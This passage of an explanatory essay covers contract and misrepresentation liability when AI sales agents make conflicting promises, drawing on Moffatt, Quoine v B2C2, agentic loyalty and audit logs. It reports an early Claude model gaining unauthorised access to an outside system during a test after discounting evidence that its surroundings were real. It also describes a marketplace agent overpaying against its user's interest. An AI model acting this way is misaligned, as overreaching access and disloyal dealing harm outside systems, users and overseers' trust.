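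The claim in *Moffatt* was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Air Canada lost because the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care. The decision therefore doesn't make companies liable for every statement their software produces, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. A small-claims tribunal's reasoning also doesn't bind other courts.

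The amount Ben can recover also depends on the kind of claim. Suppose he paid 900 for the microscope, an identical one costs 960 elsewhere, and he spent 20 on a wasted trip to collect his. He should get his 900 back either way. For breach of contract he could also claim the extra 60, which puts him where he would be if the seller had kept its promise. For misrepresentation he could claim the 20 instead, because the aim is to put him where he would be if nobody had made the statement.

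### Whose knowledge counts when programs contract

If the seller argues that its promise was a mistake, a court may ask what the other side knew. That question is hard to answer if the other side is also a program. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the leading case.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The number of orders on the exchange fell, and its software began to close the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed funds, buying at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software was set to ask 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, whenever it found too few orders to calculate a price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate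 of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The majority held that Quoine had broken its contract. The customers had been mistaken about whether the exchange would work, which is a circumstance of the deal and not one of its terms, and B2C2 hadn't known of any mistake. Because the programs only did what their programmers had set them to do, the court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from the time of programming until the contract was formed. It would have mattered if he had set the price knowing that only a mistaken party would accept it and intending to profit from that. The court found that he had set it mainly to protect his firm from unexpected events.

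The majority also disregarded what he learned later. He had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major" database breakdown, but that showed only what he knew after the trades. In bitemporal terms, the court's approach was equivalent to an as-of query with the moment of contract as its cutoff.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have understood if told the circumstances. He would have let Quoine reverse the trades because they could be undone without harming anyone.

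On the majority's reasoning, the seller stays bound to Ben. Its mistake was about its stock, not the terms of the promise, and a mistake of that kind doesn't void a contract at common law even if the other party knows of it. Singapore's courts have left open whether equity, a more flexible branch of the law, could help the seller if the buyer knew of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

It is harder to say how far *Quoine* applies to language models. B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input, so it made sense to examine its programmer's state of mind, but nobody chose the words that the agent sent to Ben. The trial judge expected the law on knowledge to develop, particularly for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own", and *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses such AI under Singapore law. Suppose Ben had written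 to the agent, "I know Ada has the last one, but could you promise me one too?" If a human sales assistant had read this, a court would normally treat the seller as knowing what it said. With a language model, the action record proves that the sentence was in the input, but it is unsettled whether the seller therefore knew it.

### Agents that serve two parties

So far the agent has worked for the seller alone. Many sellers will instead use an agent supplied by a marketplace, which has its own interests. Riedl and Desai call this the agentic loyalty problem. In their example, a user wants an item for under $500, and the agent finds it for $425 but buys it from another seller for $450 because the agent's company has an arrangement with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach a duty of loyalty. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

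Double promises can arise in the same way. If a marketplace earns a 5% commission on every accepted order, promising a microscope priced at 900 a second time earns it another 45, while the seller has to placate Ben. An auditor should therefore find out who wrote each part of the agent's instructions. The seller may have written "promise only what is free" and the marketplace "accept every reasonable offer", and a log that stores only the combined text doesn't show that these conflicting instructions came from different parties.

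Riedl and Desai also point out that computer science has mostly considered the agent and its user, whereas agency law protects third parties such as Ben as well. Ben needs to know whom the agent acts for so that he can tell whom to sue. Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), uses agency law to describe such problems but doubts its usual remedies. Incentives, monitoring and penalties may work poorly on agents that act very fast, at great scale and for reasons nobody can interpret. Kolt concludes that making agents visible and allocating liability will require new technical and legal infrastructure.

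Responsibility becomes harder to assign as more organisations take part. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments by how much governance the agents share, and ask who is able to act in each. The microscope examples below are not from their paper.

| Setting | Who can act | In the microscope trade |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation | The seller connects its till to the stock record |
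| Several organisations share agreed rules | The members together | A marketplace requires a reservation before any promise |
| Agents meet on the open internet | No central authority | Ben's agent deals with a seller whose stock it can't check |

Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. In such cases, the auditor has to carry out the second step separately for each organisation, because the marketplace's record may have listed the microscope as free while the seller's listed it as taken.

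Contract terms could settle some of this in advance, but lawyers are still drafting them. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) had reached its seventh version by May, but it was still a working draft that the European Law Institute had not approved.

### An incident found seven months later

An operator may hold the evidence of a mistake for months without knowing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a cybersecurity test in January 2026. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three similar incidents on 30 July, but the search had missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. Anthropic discovered the incident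 in August, when it came across the missed transcripts while preparing material for the evaluation group METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

The four outcomes fit this case fairly well, although it involved no promise. The model acted on bad data, because its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access when a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The fifth step still counts against the model, because Anthropic judged that the models in these incidents had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

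Because of the delay, the audit must also establish the day on which the operator learned of the problem, or would have learned of it by checking the record. In the shop, the record showed the double commitment from day 4, but the owner didn't check it until day 5. If Ben turned down another seller's microscope on the evening of day 4, he lost that chance because nobody had run the query, not because of the clerk's late entry.

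### Blame in hindsight

A detailed record can make every mistake look avoidable, so the people who kept the best logs are the easiest to blame. Once reviewers know there was no microscope for Ben, for example, the missing phone call seems an obvious failure.

The recording cutoff removes part of this danger, since the clerk's entry of day 4 can't appear in the answer for day 3. Hindsight can still bias the fifth step, because no query shows what check was reasonable. The seller could give that question to a reviewer who doesn't know the outcome. The reviewer would see the records of 20 promises as they stood at decision time, including some promises that ended well, and mark those that needed a call to the shop. It would be better still for the seller to set the rule beforehand ("call before promising the last one"), so that the auditor only has to establish whether the agent followed it.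 Hindsight is harmless in deciding what to repair, so there the seller should use everything it has learned since.

Fear of blame may also tempt companies to keep fewer records, but *Moffatt* shows one risk of doing so. Air Canada produced no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the Civil Resolution Tribunal assumed that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380. This inference is stronger against a company that withholds a record than against one that never made one.

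### Blaming the data

A finding of "promise on bad data" doesn't defeat Ben's contract claim, because that claim doesn't depend on fault. Nor does it show that nobody is responsible, though operators may use it as an excuse. If the agent followed its rule and the figure was wrong, the question of responsibility moves to whoever kept the stock record, which in this shop was the seller.

The excuse has some force where a claim requires fault. If the wrong figure came from a wholesaler whose data had been reliable for years, the seller could fairly say it took reasonable care, and a claim for negligent misrepresentation might fail.

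A bitemporal record lets an auditor test this defence. For each sale, the gap between its valid time and its transaction time shows how late the clerk entered it. Suppose the record showed by day 3 that the clerk had entered 40 of the last 200 sales more than a day late. The seller then had evidence before the agent wrote to Ben that its stock figure was often out of date, so "we relied on our records" would be a poor defence.
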